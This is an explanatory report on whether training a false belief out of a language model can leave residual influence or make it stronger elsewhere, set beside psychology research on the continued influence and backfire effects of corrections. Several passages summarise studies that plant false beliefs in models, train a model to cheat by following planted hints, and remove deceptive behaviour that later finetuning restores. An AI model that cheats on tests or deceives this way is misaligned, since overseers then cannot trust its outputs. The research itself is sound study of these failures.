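# Can removing a false belief from a language model make it stronger elsewhere?

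## What would it mean for a removed belief to grow stronger elsewhere?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Most of what it can tell a user comes from its training text, some of which is false. When developers notice a falsehood, a bias or an unwanted habit in a model, they usually train it further until the fault stops appearing in their tests. This may remove the fault, or it may change only the answers to the test questions and leave the fault in other tasks, or conceivably make it stronger there. Psychologists have studied a version of this problem for decades, because people often keep using a claim after learning that it is false.

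Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught a model that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on many generated documents that treat a false claim as true. Then they gave the model tasks that involve the baking temperature without asking for it directly, such as writing code for a smart oven or building a web page with a sample recipe. They planted 24 false claims in all, and models trained this way regularly acted on the false claim in such tasks, except where it flatly contradicted basic science or history.

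Slocum and colleagues did not try to remove the belief after implanting it. Suppose a developer trains the model on correct answers until it replies "350°F" nearly every time someone asks how hot the oven should be. A customer then asks the model for oven software, and it writes a program with a default setting of 450°F. Some of the old belief may have survived the training, or the training may have made the wrong setting more common than it would have been if the developer had left the belief alone. One faulty program is not enough to tell which happened.

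### Tokens, training and activations

Given a prompt, a language model computes a probability for each token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) give the example of the prompt "New Orleans is in", for which a good model assigns "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. The program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A false answer therefore has a probability too, which training moves up or down.

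Training adjusts a model's parameters, the stored numbers used in its calculations. In pretraining, developers feed the model an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjust the parameters slightly so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. Finetuning is any later, smaller round of training on material chosen for a purpose.

A language model passes each token through a series of layers before making a prediction. At each layer, the token is represented by a list of numbers, called activations, which carry information about the token and the text before it. Researchers can inspect the activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept, such as whether a statement is true. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim. Probes can go badly wrong. In earlier work, the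 same two philosophers tested probes that had separated true from false statements with more than 80% accuracy, and accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences containing "not". The probes had evidently relied on something that only correlated with truth in the original test sentences.

### When a model counts as holding a belief

Here a belief is a claim that a model treats as true in its answers, inferences and decisions. The word implies nothing about inner experience. This usage has a precedent in the philosophical view called interpretationism. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes it as the view that having beliefs is a matter of behaving in ways that make sense given those beliefs. Daniel Dennett, one of its main defenders, held that anything whose behaviour we can predict well by interpreting it this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

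A model can store a piece of information without believing it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a researcher might learn a fact by examining a model's internal states even if the model itself doesn't know it. Herrmann and Levinstein accordingly set four requirements for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use, which means that the representation helps determine what the model outputs. In the cake case, finding "450°F" in the activations with a probe after removal is worth following up, but doesn't yet establish that the model has the belief.

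In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ran the best test so far of whether the notion fits real models. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 different requests, some for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then tested whether a single number per case, read as the model's degree of belief, could predict responses they had held back. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

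Smolin and Wilder also found that, for the best models, one plain request for a probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses together. Asking an ordinary model what it believes therefore mostly works. Asking is less informative after removal training, because the training changes the same answer that is used to measure the belief. If a developer has trained a model to answer "350°F", hearing that answer reveals little about what the model believes.

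Researchers therefore need both direct questions about the targeted fact and downstream measures, which are tasks that depend on the fact without asking for it. For downstream measures besides the oven code, Slocum and colleagues asked about safety rules in commercial bakeries and for a rough estimate of what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Even a single model can give conflicting answers. After they taught one model a false inverse-cube law of gravity, it used the law to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when they asked it to criticise a text containing it.

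Direct and downstream scores also differ widely in level. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". On direct questions, the models favoured the false capital 96 to 100% of the time. In a downstream test, a guessing game that turned each model's yes-or-no answers into a choice among eight cities, the false capital won only 3 to 21% of the time. A downstream score therefore needs to be compared with another downstream score, and a downstream score of 22% beside a direct score of 6% does not show that the belief has grown stronger.

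### Ways of taking a belief out

The simplest way to remove a false belief is to finetune the model on documents or answers that state the truth. Another method is preference training, in which people or another model rate several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like the better-rated ones more likely. A third, unlearning, aims to make the model behave as if it had never seen certain data. In this report, "removal training" means any of these methods.

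"Unlearning" can mean two things, and the difference matters for beliefs. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates undoing the effect of particular examples from removing the whole concept they illustrate. If a model learned from a hundred documents that cakes bake at 450°F, a method could perfectly undo the effect of ten of them and leave the belief intact, because the model would have learned it from the other ninety anyway. Success at the first goal means matching a model trained without those ten documents, while success at the second means matching a model trained on none of the hundred.

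Developers can also skip training and put an instruction in the prompt, for example "never recommend 450°F". This leaves the model's parameters unchanged and works only while the instruction is in the model's context.

### Residual influence and rebound

An experimenter could plant the false belief in only one of two copies of a model, then give removal training to some copies of each and not to others. This makes four conditions: misled or never misled, with or without removal training.

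The copies that don't undergo removal should get neutral training, meaning an equal amount of training on material unrelated to the belief, because any further training can shift a model's answers. Tian and Rizoiu took models with planted false capitals and trained them for another 2,048 steps on text that left out the countries in question. The false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 prompts. If they had instead given those models a weak correction and the count had ended at 130, a comparison with the original 121 would have suggested that the correction strengthened the false belief, when it had actually kept the count below the 146 reached with neutral training.

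Residual influence is the effect a belief still has after removal, compared with a model that never held the belief but had the same removal training. A rebound occurs when the belief's influence on some measure is greater after removal than it would be if the same model had instead received an equal amount of neutral training.

Some invented numbers make the difference concrete. Asked directly, the misled model gives 450°F in 85% of its answers before removal training and in 6% afterwards. The downstream measure is the share of oven programs with the setting at 450°F, and removal might leave it at either of two levels:

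| Planted belief? | Further training | Oven programs at 450°F (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Neutral | 38% |
| No | Removal | 6% |
| Yes | Removal, first outcome | 22% |
| Yes | Removal, second outcome | 48% |

In the first outcome, the residual influence is 22 − 6 = 16 percentage points. Removal has helped, since the figure would have been 38% without it, but some of the influence remains. In the second outcome, the residual influence is 48 − 6 = 42 points, with a rebound of 48 − 38 = 10 points. The correction has made the oven software worse than an equal amount of irrelevant training would have, even though the direct answers look just as good as in the first outcome.

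The never-misled model needs to go through the correction too, because a correction has to name the false claim, and naming it can be enough to put it into later answers. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) found this effect in people who read about a warehouse fire. One group read that a closet held oil paint and gas cylinders, and later that the closet had been empty. Another group never saw the original claim and read only the correction, which mentioned a closet "reportedly containing" those items. When asked what had caused the fire and its effects, the second group mentioned the paint and gas about as often as the first. If the never-misled model writes 450°F in 6% of its programs after the correction, the planted belief did not cause that 6%.

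Researchers who look for harmful effects of corrections in people compare those who read a correction with those who did not. *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, a replication of an earlier experiment, made this comparison and also questioned participants before and after. The group without a correction serves the same purpose as neutral training does for models.

A similar comparison can be made when a prompt forbids a concept. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) compared prompts that never mention a concept, prompts that forbid it and prompts that openly discuss it. Their probes could read a forbidden concept from the activations much more easily than an absent one, but generally no more easily than one under open discussion. This is the pattern of a residue, because a rebound would have made the forbidden concept reliably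 easier to read than the openly discussed one.

### Spillover and reversion

Removal training can also cause spillover, meaning unintended changes, good or bad, in other beliefs or behaviours. For example, *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports that a model trained to be honest can lose the ability to keep a surprise or stay in character.

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints to wrong answers, then tried several ways of stopping it. One unlearning method stopped the model from following the hints, but the model didn't go back to solving the problems. Its cheating rate fell from 72% to under 1%, but its accuracy on questions with hints also fell, from about 10% to under 1%, and its accuracy on questions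 without hints fell from 47% to 40%.

Spillover is easy to mistake for a rebound when the only score is the error rate, because a rebound requires errors that point towards the false belief. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, misled models named the true capitals almost perfectly after correction, but played the guessing game at about the level of chance. Models that had never been misled still played well after the same correction. The damage to the misled models was severe, but they picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, so most of their errors did not point towards the false belief.

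Reversion is the return of a removed belief or tendency during later training, whereas a rebound is already present when removal ends. He and colleagues tested for reversion by training their repaired models further, either on the data that had caused the fault or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. They found that the fault was often still easy to revive in models repaired by finetuning on correct answers. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, ordinary finetuning on a few dozen examples undid the removal of deceptive behaviour.

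Residual influence and a rebound call for different responses from a developer. If 22% of the oven programs are still wrong, it makes sense to remove the belief more thoroughly, using corrections in more varied forms, perhaps including oven code, and then test again. If 48% are wrong, the removal itself has done harm, and more of the same training might push the figure higher. The developer would then do better to change the method, or to go back to the model from before the correction and fix the temperature in the oven software by hand.

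## What remains when people accept a correction?

Connor Desai and Reimers used a warehouse fire story that was already thirty years old. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow ran the original version in 1988, presenting the story in thirteen short messages and not letting participants turn back. *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) prints an adapted version, in which a stationery warehouse catches fire and a fire captain suspects a short circuit in a closet. The fifth message reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. The next few describe oily smoke, intense heat, explosions and toxic fumes, all of which burning paint and gas would explain. Near the end, a police investigator reports that the closet was empty.

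Participants then write down what they remember, spend ten minutes on an unrelated task and fill in a questionnaire. It covers facts from the messages and inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse the owner's claim. The experimenters count the answers that still depend on the paint and gas.

Many people keep giving such answers even though they remember the correction. Psychologists use the term "continued influence effect" for this reliance on information that people know has been retracted. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* (Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 30% of Wilkes and Leatherbarrow's participants still relied on the closet's supposed contents, and that 97% of those people correctly recalled the correction. In the best-known follow-up, *Sources of the Continued Influence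 Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994), more than 90% of participants referred to the paint and gas at least once. A single reference in a written summary and about twenty answers was enough to be counted, so such counts are more informative when compared with a control group.

An earlier experiment by the same pair, reported in *Memory and Discredited Information* (Johnson and Seifert, 1992), divided 64 students into three groups, including a control group. The controls, who read from the start that the closet was empty, gave an average of 1.3 answers consistent with carelessly stored chemicals. Students who read about the paint and gas and saw the correction late in the story gave an average of 3.5 such answers, and those who saw it in the very next message gave 4.0. Over 90% of the corrected students recalled the correction, and the pattern was the same without the few who didn't.

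The immediate correction tests an older explanation, that people edit their memories incompletely. A reader who has already used the paint to explain the smoke and the explosions may delete the paint from memory but miss some of the conclusions drawn from it. The students who received the immediate correction had few such conclusions to find, because they learned that the closet was empty before they read about any smoke or explosions. They must have drawn most of their conclusions afterwards, from a claim they had just seen withdrawn.

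The gap between corrected students and controls only roughly measures the influence that remains after a correction. The controls never read a correction, and reading one can itself lead people to mention the paint and gas in their answers.

### How far corrections work

In the warehouse experiments, a plain correction had almost no effect. Most later studies show more benefit, and several teams have averaged their results. They usually report the average as d, the difference between two groups' means, measured in standard deviations. If d is 1, the average member of one group scores higher than about 84% of the other group.

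Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Debunking*, combined 52 samples with 6,878 participants. The false claims had very large effects (d = 2.41 to 3.08), the corrections had large effects in the opposite direction (d = 1.14 to 1.33), and much of the false claims' influence persisted after correction (d = 0.75 to 1.06). Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and also concluded that some influence persists, but very little. The correlation was −.05, which converts to a d of about 0.1 and was only just statistically significant.

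The two teams agree that a residue exists, but their estimates of its size differ at least sevenfold. Chan, Jones and colleagues drew on only twenty experiments from eight research reports, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Counterarguments Are Critical to Debunking Misinformation*. The choice of claims also matters a lot. People have no stake in a claim made up for an experiment, such as what a fictional closet contained. For made-up claims, Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, report a correlation of .48 between correction and reduced belief, compared with only .14 for real-world misinformation.

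An average can easily mislead here, as a dispute over scientific misinformation shows. In *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2023) concluded that attempts to debunk it were on average unsuccessful. The average effect, after a later fix to the data, was a non-significant 0.11. To get it, they gave persistence effects a minus sign and pooled them with correction effects. A correction effect compares corrected people with people who saw only the false claim, while a persistence effect compares corrected people with people who never saw the claim.

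Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this pooling had produced the null result. When Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, analysed the two sets separately, he got a correction effect of 0.48 and a persistence effect of 0.39. People had changed their minds, though not all the way. (He also warned readers not to cite either number, because the underlying studies differ too much for any average to mean anything. They are still useful for showing where the zero came from.)

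In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2025) pointed out that only 28% of the experiments had measured both quantities. They also saw signs of opposite publication biases. Researchers who study corrections seemed to hold back failures, while those who study persistence seemed to hold back cases where little persisted. Pooling the data made them look more balanced.

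That is a fair reason for distrusting either average. But Chan and Albarracín are also wrong to treat a negative pooled value as a sign of backfiring, which can only be detected by comparing corrected people with uncorrected ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate a false claim at 60 out of 100 without a correction, at 40 after one, and at 10 if they never saw the claim. The correction lowered the rating by 20 points but left it 30 points above that of people who never saw the claim, so the pooled value is negative even though the correction helped.

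### Why the retracted cause keeps coming back

One explanation is that people build a mental model of an event as they read about it, linking causes to effects. If a correction removes the paint and gas, the explosions and toxic fumes no longer have a cause. On this account, readers prefer a model that contains a known error to an incomplete one.

If that's right, a claim that explains nothing should be easy to give up, or should never have much influence. In their 1993 paper, Johnson and Seifert moved the paint and gas to a shop across the street. When asked directly, 80% of these readers remembered what the shop sold, but they gave an average of only 1.13 answers consistent with the chemicals being involved. Readers who read that the same goods were in the closet, and then read the correction, gave 3.40. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow had also found that a peripheral detail had less continued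 influence than a central one.

The mental-model account also predicts that a correction will work better if it supplies another cause. Johnson and Seifert tested this with 81 students. Some read only that the closet was empty, while others also read that firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags and suspicious steel drums.

| What the students read | Answers fitting paint and gas | Answers fitting arson | Direct mentions of paint or gas |
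|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then an empty closet | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then an empty closet and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The bare denial left the students' explanations as they were. With arson available, they used arson, about as often as students who had never read about the paint. (The small rise in direct mentions after the bare denial, from 3.47 to 3.71, is no evidence of backfiring in groups of about twenty.)

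The mental-model account does not easily explain the last column. Students who had a good replacement cause still mentioned the paint or gas more than three times on average. A retrieval account explains this better. On this view, the false claim and its correction both stay in memory, and a question about explosions brings the paint to mind by association, but not necessarily the correction. A replacement helps because it competes with the false claim for retrieval, but it doesn't erase the claim. Central claims last longer because they have more links to the rest of the story.

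The success of replacement therefore fits both accounts. Other evidence is harder to explain with the simplest retrieval account, in which people rely on whatever is most familiar. Johnson and Seifert (1994) primed the false information during an intervening task to make it more available, but this did not lead people to use it in their inferences. If familiarity were all that mattered, repeating the false claim inside the correction should also do harm, but it generally helps. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 74 students as they read corrected news stories. The students read faster when the correction reminded them of the original claim, which Wong and colleagues take as a sign that the reminder made it easier to fit the new information to the old.

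A third line of evidence, from studies of working memory, is inconclusive. If the difficulty is in combining the correction with the story, people who can hold more in mind at once should do better. Some studies have found that they do, and others have found no relation. The two accounts seem complementary. The role a claim plays in the story largely determines how much people use it, while retrieval explains how a claim they know to be false gets into their answers at all.

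### What makes a correction stick

Corrections rarely remove all of a false claim's influence, but some do. Kan and colleagues varied whether a correction named the false claim and whether it offered an alternative. In one of their experiments, people mentioned a retracted detail in an average of 1.29 out of six answers when the correction gave no alternative, and 0.72 when it gave one. Under some conditions, people whose correction did both answered like people who had never encountered the false claim. On one measure, people whose correction did neither answered as if they had received no correction.

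Chan, Jones and colleagues found that more detailed rebuttals were associated with larger correction effects but also, to their surprise, with more persistence of the misinformation. This is a correlation across studies, so it doesn't show that the detail caused the persistence. Experimenters may have written longer rebuttals for claims that were harder to correct.

How firmly people have learned the claim and its retraction also matters. In *Correcting false information in memory*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2011) varied both, by repeating messages in one experiment and distracting readers in another. Stronger retractions reduced the influence of strongly learned claims, but even a strong retraction did not eliminate the influence of a weakly learned one, so repeating a correction has limits. In Walter and Tukachinsky's review, corrections were likewise less effective against claims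 that people had met several times. Chan, Jones and colleagues also found that claims persisted more when people had come up with their own reasons for believing them.

Some people may keep using a claim because they don't believe the retraction, which can be reasonable if the original source was more credible. Guillory and Geraci told participants about a politician seen taking a bribe and found that the retraction worked better from a trustworthy source, while the source's expertise made no difference. Their "experts" included the politician's own campaign manager, so the test of expertise was questionable. *Can you believe it?* (Ecker and Antonio, 2021) repeated the comparison with better-chosen sources across several news stories. It also found that trustworthiness mattered and expertise did not, and that retractions from untrustworthy sources had no effect.

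O'Rear and Radvansky suggested that a retracted claim continues to influence only people who disbelieve the retraction, which would make the effect much less puzzling. Ecker and Antonio did find that belief in the retraction predicted how much people relied on the false claim, but substantial influence remained even when participants rated the retraction as highly credible.

Time is the least understood of these factors. Walter and Tukachinsky report that corrections work less well when they come long after the false claim. Standard experiments don't measure what happens in the weeks after a correction, because participants answer the questions about ten minutes after reading the story. The retrieval account suggests that reliance on the claim would rise again if people forgot the correction sooner than the claim.

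### When people do let go

Claims about a person's character seem easier to retract than claims about the cause of a fire. In a study by Ecker and Rodricks, participants who read that a student had slapped his girlfriend, and then read a retraction, judged him as if they had never heard the accusation. But Thorson found that a false report that a political candidate had received donations from a convicted felon still hurt the candidate after it was corrected, though only among participants who supported the other party.

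In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with about 300 people each. Participants read 27 statements about a man called John, most of them dull. One was damning. In the first experiment it said that John had an affair with his best friend's wife, in the second that he kicked his dog in the head, and in the third that he cut down his neighbours' beloved chestnut tree. Some participants later read a message retracting it. The control group read a harmless statement instead of the damning one.

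In the affair and tree experiments, people liked John about as much after the retraction as the control group did. In the dog experiment, the story lowered his likability by 1.51 points on a seven-point scale without a retraction and by 0.31 with one, so the retraction undid about four fifths of the damage. Answers to inference questions showed the same pattern across the three experiments.

These retractions only denied the accusations and offered no alternative explanation. The mental-model account can explain why participants gave up the accusation about the affair, since a picture of John is coherent enough without it. It can also explain why they kept believing the one about the dog, because another statement said that John and his wife had taken the dog to the vet with a head injury, which needs a cause. But the account predicts that they would also keep believing the accusation about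 the tree, and they gave it up. They had read that John now enjoyed an uninterrupted view because the neighbours' tree was gone, and the retraction left its disappearance unexplained.

The two experiments that detected no remaining influence also don't prove there was none. Mickelberg and colleagues tested whether the remaining differences were small enough to count as negligible, but the tests were inconclusive, as was an analysis combining all three experiments. The results fit a real difference between the stories, but they fit equally well with a small true effect that studies of this size would detect only some of the time.

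Whether a claim is positive or negative can also matter. In a study of COVID-19 messages, *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, corrections cancelled the persuasive effect of positive misinformation but not of negative misinformation. The corrections were equally strong in both cases, but the negative claims had influenced people more, so some of their effect remained.

### Remembering a correction and using it

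In the 1993 warehouse study with the shop across the street, Johnson and Seifert asked all 61 students what was responsible for the fire, the kind of direct question a developer might put to a corrected model. Only 13.1% blamed the paint and gas, but elsewhere in their answers 64.5% referred to these materials at least once without any sign of doubt. The direct question therefore understated how much the students relied on the claim, even though the 61 included some who had read no correction.

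How well people remember a correction is also a poor guide to how well it worked. In the arson experiment, 95% of the students who got the bare denial recalled it, yet they kept explaining the fire with paint and gas as if they had never read it. Of the students who also learned of the arson, only 75% recalled the correction, but the group relied on paint and gas far less.

Inference questions can instead overstate how much people still believe. Someone asked "What could have caused the explosions?" may answer "paint cans" as a guess, without believing it. Mickelberg and colleagues allowed for this when they scored the open answers about John. They gave a full point for a flat statement that he had the affair, half a point for "may have had an affair?", and none for an answer that mentioned the accusation only to say that someone had retracted it.

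## Do corrections ever strengthen the belief they target?

A correction that removes only part of a false belief still helps. But in the 2010s, many journalists and science communicators feared that correcting a false claim would make people believe it more than if nobody had corrected them. Psychologists call this the backfire effect, and it is the closest parallel in research on people to a rebound in a language model. The effect became famous because of a few small experiments, but it mostly disappeared when other researchers repeated them with more people and better measures.

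### Iraqi weapons and a flu flyer

Nyhan and Reifler (2010) named the backfire effect in *When Corrections Fail*. In autumn 2005, they had 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news story about a speech in which President George W. Bush spoke of the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. The speech could leave a reader thinking that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. For some students, the story also described the Duelfer Report, which documented that Iraq had no stockpiles and no active weapons programme before the invasion. All the students then rated how strongly they agreed that Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction.

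Among the 97 students who were not conservatives, 22% agreed with the statement without the correction and 13% with it. Among the 33 conservatives, 32% agreed without the correction and 64% with it. Nyhan and Reifler's explanation was that readers think of reasons to reject an unwelcome fact, and those who do so vigorously enough may end up with more reasons for their old view than they had before.

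The 33 conservatives were split between the two versions of the story, so the doubling amounts to roughly four or five people. The statement they rated was also odd because it combined several claims: that Iraq had an active weapons programme and large stockpiles, and that Saddam Hussein managed to hide or destroy the weapons right before American forces arrived. Someone who had just learned that there were no weapons to find might consider the statement more plausible than before, because hiding or destroying them would explain why nobody found any.

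The following spring, Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq experiment in a second round with 197 students, using a simpler article and statement. This time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had had the weapons. They suggested several reasons for the change: Republican leaders had moved away from the weapons argument by then, the war may have mattered less to conservatives, and the new wording was perhaps less ambiguous. They also tested whether distrust of the press affected the results by attributing the articles to either the *New York Times* or the Fox News website, and found no detectable difference.

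Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz never published the other founding result, which makes it harder to judge. They gave people a flyer that set "myths" about the flu vaccine beside facts. According to *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020), the manuscript reported that people misremembered a substantial share of the myths as facts half an hour after reading the flyer, and that they had a more negative attitude to the vaccine than people who had not seen it.

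Only the second finding is evidence of backfire, because only it compares people who saw the flyer with people who did not. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, point out that several studies often cited as evidence of backfire lacked such a comparison and also didn't measure belief before the correction.

### Two explanations with different predictions

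The two founding studies led to two explanations. Nyhan and Reifler's worldview explanation is that people defend something they care about when a correction threatens it. If so, corrections should backfire when they target important, politically charged claims, among people who strongly believe them.

A correction may also strengthen a false belief by making it more familiar, even in people who are not committed to it. People tend to take familiar statements as true, a well-established finding known as the illusory truth effect. A correction usually has to repeat the false claim, so a message that apricot seeds do not cure cancer also strengthens the association between apricot seeds and curing cancer. Familiarity fades more slowly than memory for details, such as the word "not". If this explanation is right, corrections should do the most harm after some days, and with claims that people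 have never heard before, because the first encounter adds the most familiarity.

The flu flyer repeated the myths, but some people also have strong views on vaccination. Swire-Thompson and colleagues note that either mechanism could have produced the result.

### Repeating the experiments

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter ran the largest test of the worldview explanation, using issues they chose because backfire seemed likely. In five experiments with more than 10,000 people, they corrected misleading statements by American politicians on 52 issues, and no correction backfired. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly moved beliefs towards the facts on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

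An early draft of the work, which Poynter (2016) reported on, covered 36 issues and 8,100 people. It found one backfire, on Iraqi weapons, which is absent from the published total. If committed people generally respond to corrections by believing the false claim more strongly, some of the other 35 issues should have shown it too. A single backfire on the original topic looks more like a peculiarity of that topic, or of how the question was worded.

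Haglin (2017), in *The limitations of the backfire effect*, repeated a later experiment by Nyhan and Reifler, in which a correction about the flu vaccine had backfired among people worried about side effects. She used the same method and questions and found no backfire. Nyhan and Reifler then worked with Wood and Porter to test a correction of a claim Donald Trump had made about crime. The correction reduced misperceptions among both his supporters and his opponent's.

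Researchers have also reported worldview backfire among Republicans on climate change, among politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin on the "death panels" myth about health care reform, and among attentive right-wing participants on a made-up story about politicians misusing public money. Swire-Thompson and colleagues observe that the effect almost always appears in a subgroup, and that the subgroup varies from study to study. A researcher who checks enough subgroups will find one whose belief grew stronger by chance.

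The evidence has not supported the familiarity explanation either. Cameron and colleagues used the original flu flyer alongside other formats and tested people again after a week. Every format reduced misconceptions. The flyer with the myths did best, and a version that left them out did worst.

The best published evidence for familiarity backfire came from a 2017 study in which Pluviano and colleagues gave 120 people either one of several messages about childhood vaccines or an unrelated text. A week later, those who had read myths paired with facts believed more strongly that vaccines cause side effects and are linked to autism than those who had read the unrelated text, and were less inclined to vaccinate. The format gave some reason to expect this because, as *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* explains, theories of memory predict the most trouble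 when true and false statements appear close together and compete for recall.

*Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated the experiment in 2021 with 380 people. It used Pluviano's materials but measured each outcome with seven questions instead of one. It also added a condition designed to be as likely as possible to backfire, in which people read ten myths labelled as myths, with no facts to replace them. No message increased misconceptions compared with the unrelated text, either immediately or after a week. The same was true for parents, for the third of participants most concerned about vaccines, and for an analysis restricted to Pluviano's original questions. The myths paired with facts reduced belief in side effects and in the autism link, at least at first, but no message changed people's willingness to vaccinate. The study could have missed small effects, so it is stronger evidence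 against a large backfire like the one Pluviano reported than against a slight one.

### Correcting a claim that nobody has heard

The familiarity explanation remained plausible mainly for claims that readers had never heard. Most people already know the common vaccine myths, so repeating one adds little familiarity. Correcting an unknown claim might do more harm, because the correction also introduces the reader to the claim.

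Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick tested this with twelve obscure claims, half of them true, such as the true claim that Scotland's national animal is the unicorn. One group saw only fact-checks, which repeated each claim with a green tick or a red cross and no explanation. A week later, this group rated statements that depended on the claims (the downstream measure) and then the claims themselves. Another group answered the same questions without seeing any claims or fact-checks beforehand.

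In the first experiment, with 371 people, the fact-checks backfired slightly on the downstream measure. On a scale from 0 to 10, reasoning in line with the false claims averaged 5.40 among people who had seen the fact-checks and 5.06 among those who had not. The direct ratings were almost the same in the two groups, at 4.39 and 4.38. This is the pattern to expect if a correction strengthens a belief in ways that direct questions don't detect.

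But the effect did not reappear in Ecker and colleagues' second experiment, which 939 people completed. This experiment was preregistered, meaning that they fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance. After a week, the downstream scores were 4.99 with the fact-checks and 5.01 without. People tested immediately after reading the fact-checks scored only 3.65, so the corrections had worked at first and then worn off. A third experiment, in which some people read the fact-checks while doing a distracting task, did not find the effect either.

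*Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (Prike, Blackley and colleagues, 2023) addresses a possible objection from work by Autry and Duarte. They had argued that a fact-check with a red cross is too easy to understand, and that the danger lies in plain denials of things nobody has suggested. In one of their experiments, such a denial (that a car was not blue, for example) increased reliance on the denied detail, but the effect was no longer significant in their second experiment, which used more stories. Prike and colleagues also suspected that some of the denials were strange. If readers are told that a table was not square when no one has mentioned a table, they may well wonder why anyone would say so.

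They therefore wrote news reports in which a denial would seem natural, and tested them in three experiments with 1,156 people in total. In one report, a Tokyo football club leaves its star winger out of an important match. Some versions begin by blaming a failed drug test, and in some, the club's chairman later denies that a drug test was the reason. The versions cover the same four conditions as a test for rebound in a model: false claim and denial, false claim only, denial only, and neither.

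In the first experiment, 276 people each read four reports, one in each condition, and answered open-ended questions such as what a good headline would be. When a report stated the false cause, adding a denial reduced references to that cause, but they remained more common than when a report contained only the denial. Reports with only the denial did not lead to significantly more references than reports with neither. Most answers in these last two conditions did not refer to the false cause, so the experiment was not very sensitive to small differences between them.

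The second experiment used rating scales to avoid this problem. Half of its 604 participants answered a week after reading. The table gives the size of the reduction the denial produced, in standard deviations.

| When people answered | After reading the false claim | Without reading the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| One week later | 0.39 | No significant effect |

The last cell matters most for the familiarity explanation, because these people first encountered the false cause in a denial and then had a week to forget the denial. Prike and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were 11.94 times more probable if the denial had no effect than if it had one. For people who had read the false claim, backfire would mean that the denial strengthened an existing belief, but the denial was still helping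 after a week.

Reliance on the false causes rose over the week, even among people who had read neither the claim nor the denial. Prike and colleagues suspect that people who had forgotten the reports were guessing, and that the false causes were plausible guesses. Without the groups that received no correction, the rise could easily have looked like a belief returning after its correction.

### When people distrust the correction

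For their third experiment, Prike and colleagues looked for denials that people would doubt. Participants never read the false claim stated as fact. In two reports, the denial came from someone with an obvious interest. A city spokesperson denied that stadium construction had caused a budget deficit, and an athlete's agent denied a failed drug test. The other two reports, about a house fire and a car crash, had more believable denials. In a pilot test, people had rated their scepticism at 6.2 out of 10 for the first pair and 3.2 for the second.

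The distrusted denials backfired on the open-ended questions, where people who read them referred to the denied cause more often than people who read the same reports without a denial. The distrusted denials had no effect on the same people's rating-scale answers (the Bayes factor favoured no effect by 8.86 to 1). The believable denials reduced reliance on the denied cause as measured by those scales, but made no significant difference to the open-ended answers.

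One reason to doubt the backfire is that scores on open-ended questions start close to zero. If hardly anyone thinks of the sports arena unprompted, mentioning it can only raise the score. The reports themselves also expressed scepticism, and they differed in other ways too. However, the scorers gave no points to answers that mentioned the cause only to reject it, and some participants clearly inferred the opposite of the denial. One wrote that officials had ruled out the sports arena, "so it is probably due to the sports arena".

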